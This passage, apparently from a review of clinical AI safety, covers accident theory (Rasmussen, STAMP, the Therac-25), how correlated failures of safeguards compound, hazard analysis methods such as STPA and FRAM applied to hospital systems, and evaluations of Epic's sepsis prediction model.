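*Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) offers an explanation for why an organisation's defences weaken over the years, which the Swiss cheese model and coupling do not explain. People can usually do a job in many ways, within three limits: the organisation must not go bankrupt, the workload must stay bearable, and the work must stay safe. Managers push for lower costs, and staff look for ways to save effort. Both pressures move everyday practice towards the safety limit. Rasmussen calls this movement migration, which is separate from drift in a model's performance.

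Having several safeguards makes gradual movement towards unsafe practice harder to see. If a nurse skips one of three checks, the other two usually catch any error, so the skipped check looks unnecessary. Whether skipping it is dangerous depends on what colleagues in other departments have skipped, which the nurse cannot see. Rasmussen concludes that layered defences tend to decay when cost pressure dominates. In the Zeebrugge ferry disaster, the people responsible for the ship's design, passenger numbers, timetable and docking procedure had each adapted to their own pressures, and together these adaptations created the conditions for a capsize. Court reports on this and other disasters led Rasmussen to reject the explanation that they were coincidences of independent failures. On this account, a cascade may take years to build up, and the mistake that sets off the accident may be a small,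 everyday one.

Something similar happened with the Therac-25. Operators complained that entering treatment data took too long, so AECL let them copy values by pressing return. On some days one clinic had about 40 stoppages for a low dose rate, and operators got into the habit of pressing "P" to resume. In November 1985, Canada's radiation regulator told AECL to make such malfunctions end the treatment. AECL only cut the permitted retries from five to three, and four months later the first Tyler patient received an overdose.

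Rasmussen's preferred remedy is to make the safety limit visible and let people practise working near it. A wider safety margin may not last, because people adapt to it. For example, if a hospital adds a second reader for AI-drafted letters, the first may start to read faster. The theory is incomplete as a way of predicting accidents, because almost every hospital is under pressure to save time and money. To use it, a hospital has to measure how far practice has moved toward the limit, for instance by counting how often staff sign drafts within a few seconds.

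### Leveson: accidents as a loss of control

Rasmussen described risk management as a control problem, and Leveson developed this idea into an accident model called STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), she set out to go beyond assigning blame and include social and organisational structures in explanations of accidents.

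STAMP starts from constraints the system must enforce. For the Therac-25, one constraint was that the strong beam must never fire without the filter in place. Software, operators, managers and regulators all act as controllers. Each acts on the level below, receives feedback from it, and decides what to do next based on its model of the situation. An accident occurs when this control is inadequate because nobody specified a necessary constraint, an action was wrong or late, or feedback was missing or misleading. A cascade is then a loss of control that spreads between levels, as bad information from one leads to bad decisions at another.

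Leveson accepts that chain-of-events models work well for broken physical components and fairly simple systems. They are less suited to accidents in which every component works as its designers intended, as when the screening tool's correct referrals overwhelmed a specialist clinic. The Therac-25 only partly fits this description, because its software contained a coding error. Leveson and Turner consider that unusual, since most computer-related accidents come from wrong or incomplete requirements.

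The coding error in the Therac-25 was also in the Therac-20, where it injured nobody. When students at the University of Chicago edited treatment settings in unconventional ways, they kept blowing the Therac-20's fuses, but its independent circuits stopped the beam from turning on. Leveson and Turner conclude that safety is "a quality of the system in which the software is used".

STAMP also includes the control loops above the operator. Pressing "P" was reasonable for an operator who had been taught that an overdose was virtually impossible and whose screen showed 6 units out of 202. Feedback at higher levels was also poor. In February 1986, AECL told a hospital in Yakima, Washington, that the machine could not have caused a patient's burns and that there were apparently no similar cases, although it had investigated an injury in Hamilton, Ontario, the previous summer. American rules then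 required manufacturers, but not hospitals, to report injuries, so users learned of the accidents mostly from one another. Fixing individual software errors did not make the machine safe, and AECL eventually had to add hardware safeguards.

Psych Safety's *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, a summary of Leveson's paper, describes STAMP as demanding to apply because the analyst has to model the whole control structure. STPA uses the same model and requires this work before anything has gone wrong.

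### The arithmetic of layered defences

None of these theories gives a hospital grounds to assume that its safeguards fail independently of one another. Simple arithmetic shows how much that assumption can matter. With two checks, the chance that an error reaches the patient is:

P(error) × P(check A misses it, given the error) × P(check B misses it, given that A missed it)

Each further check adds another factor, which is the chance that it misses an error that all the earlier checks missed. The chance of harm is the product of these factors multiplied by the chance that an undetected error injures the patient. For simplicity, we assume that it always does.

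Suppose a language model proposes 50 wrong doses during a set of calm shifts and another 50 during a set of busy ones. A pharmacist checks each dose, then a nurse. The miss rates are invented:

| | Calm shifts | Busy shifts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong doses | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Pharmacist's miss rate | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| Wrong doses left after the pharmacist | 10 | 40 | 25 |
| Nurse's miss rate | 10% | 70% | 40% |
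| Wrong doses that reach patients | 1 | 28 | 14.5 |

A manager who knew only the average miss rates would calculate 50 × 50% × 40% = 10 wrong doses, but the true average is 14.5. The nurse's 40% rate is too low for this calculation because 40 of the 50 wrong doses that get past the pharmacist arrive during busy shifts, when the nurse is busy too. The nurse misses 29 of the 50, or 58%, so the correct calculation is 50 × 50% × 58% = 14.5.

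The whole discrepancy in this example arises because the same workload affects both the nurse and the pharmacist. They don't influence each other, and within each kind of shift their misses are independent.

The same reasoning changes which remedy looks best. Suppose the hospital adds a doctor's check that misses 10% of the remaining errors on calm shifts and 90% on busy ones, so 50% on average. The number of wrong doses reaching patients would fall from 14.5 to about 12.7, rather than halving as the manager would expect, because the doctor is least effective when most of the errors are getting through. If the hospital instead made half of its busy shifts calm and kept only two checks, the number would fall to about 7.8.

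### When safeguards share a weakness

Workload makes the checks in this example fail together more often than they would by chance. A common-cause failure is the extreme case. If the pharmacist's screen and the nurse's screen both take a patient's weight from the same faulty data feed, the nurse will miss nearly every dosing error that the pharmacist misses, however careful both are. The Therac-25's computer was a similar shared weakness because a software error could put the turntable in the wrong place and also defeat the check on its position.

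The same problem can affect many hospitals at once. Suppose 20 hospitals use AI tools, and each has a 5% chance per year of a serious failure caused by a bad software update. On average, one hospital a year will be affected. If the hospitals use unrelated suppliers, there is a 64% chance that at least one fails in a given year, but practically no chance that all 20 do. If they share a supplier that sends every hospital the same update, there is a 5% chance each year that all 20 fail together, and otherwise none do. When they all fail, neighbouring hospitals can't take over patients or lend a working system. No hospital could detect the shared risk from its own records, because its own risk is 5% in both cases.

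Sharing a supplier also has an advantage if reports of injuries get through, because one repair can reach every hospital and an injury at one can serve as a warning to the rest. AECL had installed only eleven Therac-25s, yet staff at Yakima and Tyler did not know of the injuries elsewhere.

### Do such probabilities mean anything?

Safety specialists disagree about whether to calculate the probability of an accident in a complex system. Leveson (2017), in *The Therac-25*, argues that nobody can assign a meaningful probability to a specific software flaw, because anyone who knew enough about the flaw to do so could fix it.

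The history of the Therac-25 supports this argument. In 1983, AECL drew up a fault tree, a diagram that derives the chance of an accident from the chances of smaller failures. The tree left out programming errors and gave, without justification, a probability of 10⁻¹¹ that the computer would select the wrong energy and 4 × 10⁻⁹ that it would select the wrong mode. After the Hamilton injury, AECL modified a switch that it suspected, but could not prove, was at fault, and claimed that safety had improved by "at least five orders of magnitude". A physicist at Yakima later wrote that, because of this claim, staff there had not believed their burned patient could have received an overdose. The claim therefore weakened a safeguard, because it made people who might have stopped the later accidents less suspicious of the machine.

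Leveson reports that in every software-related accident she had helped investigate or read about, someone had used a probabilistic assessment to persuade decision-makers that it could not happen. She offers as an alternative SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which accepts only verifiable facts as evidence, not predicted probabilities. The Navy lost a submarine every three years on average before the programme began in 1963, and lost no SUBSAFE submarine in the following 54 years. Perrow's theory suggests a further objection to probabilistic assessment, which is that an analyst can't assign a probability to an interaction nobody has thought of. Kroll and colleagues add that such calculations often rely on manufacturers' figures for properly maintained components, although real organisations neglect maintenance.

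Leveson acknowledges that engineers often defend these calculations as necessary for making decisions. The defence has some merit, because a hospital choosing between another pharmacist and a new alert has to judge how many errors each would stop, and others can at least challenge an explicit estimate. Rasmussen, who was critical of models based on separate errors, noted that society accepts large hazardous plants only if their operators can demonstrate a very low probability of an accident. An analyst could also avoid the error in the two-check example by measuring miss rates separately on busy shifts.

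The case against probabilities is also weaker than it looks. Accident investigations give a biased sample of assessments, because an assessment that was right doesn't lead to an investigation. SUBSAFE involves much more than a ban on predictions, so we can't tell from its record what the ban contributed.

Asking whether anyone could have counted the events resolves much of the disagreement. A statistical rule of thumb is that if something has not happened in *n* independent cases, its true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3/*n*. The clinic in Tyler had treated more than 500 patients on its Therac-25 before the first accident, a record compatible with an overdose for one patient in every 170. AECL put the probability of the machine selecting the wrong mode at 4 × 10⁻⁹. If that figure meant the risk per treatment, supporting it from experience would have required about 750 million treatments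 without a wrong mode.

If a language model proposes wrong doses every week, a hospital can count how many of them each check catches. The formula is useful for frequent errors like these, as long as conditions stay close to those in which the hospital measured the miss rates. Rasmussen's work suggests that those rates may change once staff know that another check follows theirs. For rare combinations of failures, a probability is mostly a guess, and a hospital would do better to search for dangerous interactions and remove them.

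### Cascade models written for AI

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 extend these ideas to AI. In *From Failure Modes to Reliability Awareness in Generative and Agentic AI System*, Lin and Zhang (2025) divide an AI system into eleven layers, from computer hardware and power supply through models and data to the planning done by AI agents. In one of their medical examples, a memory fault in a graphics processor silently distorts the analysis of an MRI scan and leads to a wrong diagnosis. They offer this as an illustration and give no case, date or frequency. They also propose a way to score how well an organisation recognises such risks, but a high score would not show that the organisation has fewer failures.

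Xing and Lin (2025), in *Looking Forward*, use the same eleven layers to set out a research agenda. They expect failures to travel upwards more often than downwards, because the upper layers depend on the lower ones. This is plausible, but they offer no counts to support it. Their proposed defences include a map of the dependencies between layers, monitoring that covers several layers at once, and checkpoints where the system examines an output before passing it on. One checkpoint would send an output to a person when the model is highly uncertain about it. This would miss errors the model is confident about, because the check relies on the model that made them, but Xing and Lin also recommend cross-checking conclusions by independent means.

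They acknowledge that redundancy is expensive and suggest reducing it when the risk is low. Rasmussen's work gives a reason for caution, because an organisation under cost pressure has an incentive to judge the risk low, and nothing visible happens when it removes a check that usually finds nothing.

People are largely missing from the eleven layers, apart from a few entries such as alert fatigue. They are the main subject of Ahmed, Anni and Rony (2026), in *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration*, who draw together research from health care, journalism, defence and other fields. They group the risks into six clusters:

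- misplaced trust;
- mental overload;
- unclear accountability;
- loss of skill;
- conflicting goals;
- anxiety and stress caused by AI.

Ahmed and colleagues also describe how one risk can lead to another. A hospital might add detailed explanations to an AI tool so that doctors can judge its advice. Reading the explanations takes effort, so overloaded doctors fall back on shortcuts and accept wrong advice more readily than before. A trial could test this by varying the length of the explanations and counting how often doctors accept advice known to be wrong. The researchers present their model as a basis for future empirical work and have not tested it.

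All three papers are therefore conceptual, as is Sebin and Karaman Sebin's pathway with its five control points. Kroll and colleagues draw on selected disasters rather than measurements. Among the recent work on AI, Wind and colleagues' experiment on radiology questions does contain measurements, but it covers only one link, from the material a language model receives to its answer. None of these works reports how often a later check misses the errors that an earlier one has already missed, which is the figure the two-check example depends on. To measure it, researchers would have to follow the same wrong outputs through every check on a working ward and record how busy the staff were each time.

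## Finding hazards before an AI tool is used

A hospital can measure how often its checks fail together only once a tool is in use. Before that, it can do a prospective hazard analysis, in which a team works out how the system could become dangerous and changes the design or the working arrangements to prevent it. In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the team looks for unsafe instructions and the misleading information that leads to them. STPA is based on STAMP, Leveson's theory of accidents as a loss of control. In the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), the team maps how normal variations in linked tasks combine. The older alternatives are failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) and the hazard and operability study (HAZOP).

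### STPA step by step

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) sets out the procedure in four steps. Suppose a hospital plans to install a tool that reads patients' records and alerts a nurse to possible sepsis.

The team first lists the losses that the hospital refuses to accept, which here might be a death from untreated sepsis and an injury from unneeded antibiotics. It then defines the hazards that could lead to those losses. One hazard is that a patient has sepsis and nobody who could treat it knows. The team reverses this hazard to get a constraint that someone able to start treatment must learn of a suspected case within a set time. The hazard is the same whether it comes from a poor model, a lost network connection or a nurse who is busy at another bed, so the team can define it without presuming that the software is to blame.

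Next, the team draws the control structure, a diagram of who or what directs whom and what information comes back. The tool alerts the nurse, the nurse calls the doctor, and the doctor orders antibiotics. Information comes back when the nurse measures the patient's temperature and blood pressure and enters them in the record, which the tool reads. In STAMP's terms, the tool, the nurse and the doctor are all controllers, and each one's picture of the situation is its process model.

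The third step is to ask how each control action could be unsafe. STPA has four categories for this, shown here for the tool's alert:

| How the action is unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Missing | No alert appears for a patient who is developing sepsis |
| Wrong | An alert for a well patient draws the nurse away from an ill one |
| Mistimed or out of order | The alert appears after the patient's blood pressure has collapsed |
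| Stopped too soon or too late | The alert clears after one normal reading, before anyone has seen it |

Finally, the team looks for scenarios that would explain each unsafe action. An alert may be missing because someone set the threshold for a different ward. The tool may be working from old readings because the nurse wrote them on paper and typed them in two hours later. Or the tool may send the alert on time, but to a nurse whose shift has ended. Each scenario suggests a requirement. To address the two-hour delay, for instance, the hospital might require the tool to display the age of its latest reading and to stop showing patients as low-risk when it has no recent readings for them.

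Thomas (2024) illustrates the reasoning with a spacecraft that crashed while landing. The unsafe action was the computer's command to shut off the engines in mid-air. The computer's process model was wrong because vibration from the unfolding legs had produced a false touchdown signal. The handbook adds that such signals were normal for these legs, but the software requirements didn't mention them. The cause was therefore in the specification, so replacing a part would not have helped.

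*STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) sets out a more formal way to construct scenarios, partly because beginners can get stuck at this step and partly so that reviewers can find gaps.

### Adaptive radiotherapy in Boston

In online adaptive radiotherapy, staff scan the patient at the treatment session and produce a new plan from that day's image, rather than delivering a plan prepared in advance as in conventional radiotherapy. Massachusetts General Hospital installed Varian's Ethos system for this purpose in 2022 and connected it to another company's records system. *Systems‐theoretic process analysis of a CT‐guided online adaptive radiation therapy system* (Foote, McClatchy and colleagues, 2025) describes an STPA that began before the first treatment and continued through the first year.

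Wegener and colleagues, who analysed Ethos separately, describe its workflow as driven by AI, but Foote and colleagues call it highly automated and do not specify which steps use machine learning. The Boston study is therefore better evidence about how staff work with heavy automation than about faults specific to machine learning.

The team consisted of four physicists, a physics resident and two dosimetrists, who plan radiation doses. They identified 119 control actions and 496 ways these could be unsafe. Of these, 262 could lead to incorrectly delivered radiation and 448 to strain or delay in the workflow, which means many could do both. Delay matters clinically because the patient's anatomy may change in the meantime, so that the new plan no longer fits.

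The team then judged whether existing quality checks would catch each unsafe action. They expected the checks to catch 257 and set these aside. The other 239 needed mitigation. The checks might catch 144 of these, but probably would not catch the remaining 95. In one of the 95, a therapist forgets to copy the patient's set-up information from the records system into Ethos, or doesn't know where to enter it. Many errors in outlining organs on the daily image were among the 144, because a radiation oncologist reviews the outlines before the system generates a plan.

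For each unsafe action, the physicists also listed possible causes. Distraction or accidental omission accounted for 20.1% of the recurring causes, rushing for 17.2%, and poor or missing training for 15.9%. Foote and colleagues conclude that most unsafe actions came from people interacting with the system rather than from system failure.

These percentages describe what experts thought could happen, not recorded accidents. The design of the analysis also favoured the conclusion. Its diagram showed only staff as controllers, so every unsafe control action was something a person did or failed to do. Of the twelve recurring causes, only software failure or downtime was clearly technical. The forgotten set-up information counts as a human omission, but it also reflects a weakness in the software layer, since nobody would have to copy the information if the two companies' systems exchanged it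 automatically.

Some of the 257 actions that the team set aside may also be dangerous. Rushing can both cause an error and weaken the check that should catch it, as it did for the pharmacist and nurse on busy shifts. An unsafe action that normally seems easy to detect may be missed when staff are rushed.

After the analysis, the hospital introduced formal credentials for staff who work on adaptive treatments, a physicist-led team meeting before each adaptive treatment, and a second physicist's review after each session. Foote and colleagues believe these measures have limited the impact of unsafe actions by making staff more aware of weak points. They could not measure the effect on error rates because they were revising the workflow and the analysis at the same time. They also report no unsafe actions outside their list in over 600 treatment sessions. This is only weak evidence that the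 list is complete, because the team was still using experience from the first year to revise it, and some unsafe actions may have gone unnoticed.

### Choosing among 595 scenarios

STPA has no standard way to decide which scenarios to tackle first. Hindmarsh, Crowe and colleagues (2026) had to choose among 595 in *A prospective hazard analysis of real‐time adaptive helical tomotherapy*, a study of Radixact Synchrony. This radiotherapy machine takes X-ray images every few seconds during treatment and adjusts the beam as the tumour moves. The researchers' diagram contained 21 control actions, from which they derived 108 unsafe ones.

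In one of these, the radiation therapist loads a treatment plan without entering tracking settings for that patient. The therapist might believe the default settings are suitable. A colleague might have recorded the right settings in the wrong place, or the machine might have reverted to its defaults. The remedies proposed for these causes are tests of how much the settings affect tracking, a quick reference guide for therapists, and a single agreed place to record each patient's settings.

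The researchers deliberately ignored existing safeguards when they generated the scenarios, so the department was already controlling many of them. Clinical staff then rated how interesting each scenario was, with "interesting" meaning new, specific to the technology, hard to mitigate or not covered by existing checks. They rated 440 scenarios as uninteresting, and the team worked out remedies for the top 61. Hindmarsh and colleagues acknowledge that the ranking is subjective and specific to one department. Recent experience with the machine strongly influenced the ranking, so staff could have given a low rating to a rare but severe scenario they had never come across.

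The team treated the manufacturer's tracking algorithm as a black box because the hospital could change only its settings. This was practical for a local action plan, but it prevented the analysis from explaining errors that begin inside the algorithm.

### Computer-aided diagnosis and the limits of scope

Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp (2026), of Germany's Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems, applied STPA to software that suggests a diagnosis and explains it to a clinician, who makes the final decision. Their paper, *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems*, includes the AI software as a controller.

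They set out to prevent four losses: harm to the patient, delayed or incorrect treatment decisions, loss of clinicians' trust in the system, and inaccurate or unreliable diagnoses. They define five hazards:

- the clinician relies too heavily on the system;
- the clinician is averse to its advice even when it is sound;
- its explanations are inconsistent or unclear;
- communication between clinician and system breaks down;
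- the clinician's understanding does not match the system's output.

Some of these are closer to causes than to hazardous states. The first leads to the constraint that clinicians must not rely too heavily on the system, but a designer can't tell from this what to build. The later steps are more concrete. The researchers started with five control actions and derived 12 unsafe control actions and 22 scenarios. In one scenario, a clinician misreads a technically correct explanation because it doesn't fit the way they think about the case. The six resulting design guidelines include showing how confident the system is, letting clinicians ask for further explanation and pointing out when explanations conflict.

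Hagiwara and colleagues left data quality, algorithm failure and image acquisition out of scope. They include an incorrect diagnosis from the system as an unsafe control action but do not investigate its cause. Suppose a clinic buys a new camera that reproduces colours differently, and the model starts to mistake harmless moles for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Their analysis could be used to trace the effects of the wrong diagnosis through to the clinician's decision, but not to identify the camera as the cause. A hospital that used the guidelines would still need an analysis of the data and model, and someone would have to connect the two analyses.

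The prototype interface displays an agreement score, which measures how far different methods of explaining the AI's output pick out the same features. Disagreement is meant to warn the clinician to look more closely. The researchers calculated the score for 40 images of moles and melanomas. Two methods that highlight regions of the image had an average overlap of 0.13, meaning that both highlighted 13% of the total area that either one did. Two methods that rank medical concepts had an average similarity of 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement.

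Hagiwara and colleagues treat a score of 0.4 or below as low. The region-based score has an average of 0.13 and a variance of 0.01, so the great majority of images would count as low. In their worked example, a score of 0.363 prompts a clinician to review a suspected melanoma, even though that score is nearly three times the average. Since almost every image would trigger the same warning, it can't help clinicians pick out the doubtful cases.

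The evaluation involved no clinicians and did not test whether the AI was wrong more often when the explanations disagreed, or whether seeing the score improves decisions. The researchers acknowledge that several methods can agree because they all reflect the same faulty model, which would be a common-cause failure. They plan to study the interface with clinicians.

### FRAM and infusion pumps in intensive care

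FRAM starts from how staff normally work. The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel developed it on the premise that staff constantly adjust to shortages of time, equipment and information. These adjustments usually succeed, but occasionally they lead to an accident.

The analysts divide the work into functions, such as ordering a drug or programming a pump. They describe each function by six aspects: its input, its output, its preconditions, the resources it needs, the time available and whatever controls it, such as a protocol. They then link the output of one function to the aspects of others to show where a late or incomplete result could affect later work. These variations may cancel out or reinforce one another, and Hollnagel calls their combined effect functional resonance.

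A project on pumps that could make decisions about intravenous drugs independently of staff used FRAM and two other methods. It also examined four possible uses at different levels of automation, according to the University of York's *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Intravenous Medication Management Systems (SAM)*. *Using FRAM to explore sources of performance variability in intravenous infusion administration* (Furniss, Nelson and colleagues, 2020) reports the FRAM analysis. Clinicians and safety specialists met roughly monthly from September 2018 to May 2019 and mapped 38 functions in a 20-bed intensive care unit in the English Midlands. They mapped the unit's existing practice, in which prescriptions were on paper and nurses programmed the pumps, to understand what an autonomous pump would have to fit into.

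Practice varied most in how staff ordered, gave and double-checked drugs. In an emergency, a doctor may order a drug aloud and write the prescription afterwards. When an infusion is about to run out, a nurse may continue it before a doctor has renewed it. Some patients need 10 to 20 infusions at once but have too few access points, and some drugs can't share a line. Nurses therefore decide which drugs go first, and sometimes run one faster than usual to make room for another. A second nurse is supposed to check each infusion, but this may mean leaving another patient. The check may be thorough, brief, late or skipped, depending on how risky the infusion seems and how busy both nurses are.

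Each adjustment has a sensible reason, but together they can be dangerous. Suppose a doctor orders a drug aloud and the nurse mishears the rate. The second nurse, who should check the pump, is busy and arrives after the infusion has started. There is no written order to compare with the pump, so the second nurse asks the first what the doctor said, and the check misses the mistake. A FRAM diagram helps reveal this risk because it links the order to both the programming of the pump and the check.

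The map also shows how a well-meant safety feature could cause harm. Designers who knew only the official procedure might build a pump that will not run without a written prescription. Furniss and colleagues warn that enforcing this rule could be disastrous in urgent cases. Engineers who examined the pump alone would probably count this restriction as a safeguard. The York project therefore recommends analysing hazards across the whole clinical pathway or system.

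As a hazard analysis, the map is incomplete. Furniss and colleagues deliberately left out ordinary failures, such as selecting the wrong drug, because they wanted to understand why practice varies without first judging it good or bad. They studied one unit and were both the investigators and the participants, and the clinician most closely involved was a nurse. The study did not lead directly to any changes on the ward. It therefore can't show that FRAM makes infusions safer or would reveal the faults of a real autonomous pump. Such pumps are still uncommon. *Current status and future outlook of artificial intelligence and automation* (Ibrahim, Elkomy and colleagues, 2026) finds that most AI-enabled infusion systems remain prototypes.

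### How FMEA and HAZOP differ

In FMEA, a team maps a process and lists how each step could fail. It scores each failure for likelihood, severity and difficulty of detection, often from 1 to 10, and usually multiplies the scores to get a risk priority number. If treating the wrong patient scores 1 for likelihood, 10 for severity and 3 for detection, and a short delay scores 5, 2 and 3, both get 30, although few people would consider them equally urgent. Still, the scores give a hospital a starting point for deciding what to fix first, which STPA does not provide.

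In HAZOP, the team looks for departures from the intended design, using guide words such as "no", "more" and "late" to prompt ideas. For an infusion, "more" suggests an overdose and "no" a blocked line. The four categories in STPA prompt ideas in a similar way, but an STPA team also looks for the feedback or mistaken understanding of the situation that would explain an unsafe action. Hagiwara and colleagues argue that HAZOP does not explicitly model feedback loops, or how clinicians interpret explanations and decide how far to trust the AI.

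Leveson and Thomas extend Leveson's criticism of chain-of-events models to FMEA and HAZOP. In one of their examples, involving car ferries in Washington state, a rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while its engine was off. The moving ferries set off the devices, and the stranded cars stopped the ferry service until enough tow trucks arrived, even though the cars and the ferries had all worked as designed.

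This criticism applies less to FMEA as hospitals use it, because a hospital team usually examines the steps in a process, including what people do. When Wegener and colleagues applied FMEA to Ethos, many of the 20 highest-ranked problems involved staff not reviewing all the details of a plan. The Boston STPA had similar findings.

| Method | Starting point | What it is good at finding | What it leaves out or handles poorly |
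|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | Losses and the control structure | Unsafe interactions, even when no part has failed | Likelihood and severity |
| FRAM | Everyday work | Combinations of reasonable adjustments, and rules that do not fit practice | Frequencies and, in the York study, ordinary failures |
| FMEA | Steps in a known process | Failures at each step, with a ranking | Interactions between steps that each work as intended |
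| HAZOP | The intended design | Deviations such as too much, too little or too late | Feedback, and how clinicians interpret and trust AI |

### Cost and dependence on the analysts

Leveson and Thomas report that, in every comparison, STPA found all the scenarios that older methods found, plus many more, at much lower cost. They are prominent advocates of the method, and their evidence includes presentations at STPA's own workshops. Finding more scenarios is also less useful if staff consider three-quarters of them uninteresting, as they did in the Radixact study. Foote and colleagues cite an earlier radiotherapy comparison that concluded STPA and FMEA should not be expected to give the same results. That is a reason to use both on the most dangerous systems, if a hospital can afford it.

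STPA may also take a lot of staff time. Hindmarsh and colleagues consider FMEA relatively simple to understand and STPA hard to learn. They estimate that an analysis as comprehensive as theirs would take even an experienced team 200 to 250 staff hours, or about six weeks of one person's time. At that rate, a hospital with 20 AI tools would need 4,000 to 5,000 hours, although tools with narrower roles should take less. Hospitals could save some of this time by adapting one another's analyses, but each would have to check that the diagram matched its own equipment and working practices. Hindmarsh and colleagues also found that an outside team could do most of the work remotely, which saved clinical staff time but may have led the team to overlook some scenarios.

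All four methods depend on the judgement of the people who apply them, but at different points. In FMEA, much of that judgement goes into the scores. A team that lowers a risk priority number after introducing a checklist is recording its belief that the checklist works, which it could confirm only by counting errors. In STPA, judgement matters most in drawing the diagram. The Boston team divided its workflow into 119 control actions and the Radixact team into 21, so the larger number of unsafe actions in Boston does not mean that Ethos is more dangerous. Foote and colleagues had a second physicist and the resident review each step, but say that a different team might still reach different results.

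A hospital can test a hazard analysis by comparing it with what happens later. After a year of adaptive treatments, Wegener and colleagues compared their FMEA of Ethos with all the safety events that staff had reported. Some of the problems they had worried about did not apply, and several failures had occurred that they had not anticipated.

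## Faults that begin in data, models and software

A hazard analysis can easily miss faults in data and models because the software usually keeps running when they occur. A risk score calculated from the wrong data appears in the same place and format on the screen as a correct one, so the people who use it get no warning.

### Predicting the wrong thing

Developers train a prediction model to reproduce a target, an outcome recorded in past data. When they can't measure the outcome they care about, they choose a target they can count.

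In 2019, Obermeyer and colleagues examined a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to select patients for care-management programmes, which give extra support to people with complex needs. The algorithm predicted each patient's future costs as a stand-in for their need for care. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so at the same score, Black patients were sicker than white patients. The researchers estimated that removing this disparity would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

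The fault stayed hidden because the algorithm predicted costs well and would have passed a test against them. The nurses who ran a programme received a list of patients with high predicted costs, and they could not tell from it who was missing.

Obermeyer's team then worked with the manufacturer on a target that combined cost with health, which reduced their measure of the bias by 84%. This measure is based on whom the revised algorithm would select, not on whether patients did better. New York regulators also opened an inquiry.

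Sepsis shows that even a clinical target can be ambiguous. No single test identifies it, and official bodies define it differently for different purposes. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran one model on 198,494 hospital visits in the Mass General Brigham system and compared its scores with three definitions:

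| Definition | Main use | Visits with sepsis | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research and model development | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reporting | 2,366 | 0.94 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 |

A supplier could truthfully quote any of the three AUCs, but the highest AUC doesn't guarantee the largest share of true alarms. At every threshold, that share was larger under Sepsis-3, which counts more patients as septic.

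The Sepsis-3 label that researchers compute from records also depends on what doctors did. A patient counts as septic only if someone took a culture, such as a blood sample to test for bacteria, and gave antibiotics. If everyone misses a case and the patient never gets antibiotics, the record shows no sepsis, and a model that also missed the case is scored as correct.

### Moving to a new hospital

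The model that Dutta and colleagues tested comes from Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic health records. Epic released the first version in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. In 2021, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reported an AUC of 0.63 over 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, writes that the model failed to identify two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and that Epic disputed the study.

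Part of the gap between the claimed and measured accuracy of Epic's sepsis model came from how Epic defined sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that it defined sepsis by billing codes alone. The first version of the model also used antibiotics as an input. A score that rises after a doctor orders antibiotics can look accurate on stored records, but it gives the doctor little new information.

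The rest of the gap may reflect dataset shift, a difference between the data a model receives in use and its training data. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three studies of the first version and found an average AUC of 0.65. Almost all the variation between results (99.7%) reflected real differences rather than chance, so the average is a poor guide to performance at any one hospital. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that individual results have ranged from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83.

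Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can train on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, evaluated it over 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, all of which had tuned it locally. To compare them, the researchers set each site's threshold so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases they analysed:

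| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis, after exclusions | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold score (0 to 100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases excluded | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

The new version performed better than the old one at every site. The old version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and between 7% and 14% of its alarms were true. But the sites still differed a great deal. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, with no warning from the software.

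Epic advises against using scores from the first hour of a visit if no blood count is available, so the researchers left out patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without one (last row of the table). At Michigan, this left 69.9% of sepsis cases, so catching 60% of them means catching about 42% of all cases. The loss may be smaller than it looks, because staff probably already suspected infection in many of the excluded patients.

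Wong and colleagues suggest that the model is better at predicting sepsis that begins outside the hospital. Dutta and colleagues found a similar pattern within one health system. For predicting sepsis in the next eight hours, the model's AUC was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on wards and 0.76 in intensive care. The overall AUC was 0.89, partly because it included many emergency patients who went home, very few of whom had sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUC was 0.75. A ward manager who saw only the overall figure would expect too much from the model and might be unprepared for the number of false alarms.

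In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version, while 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second.

### Drift in one hospital system

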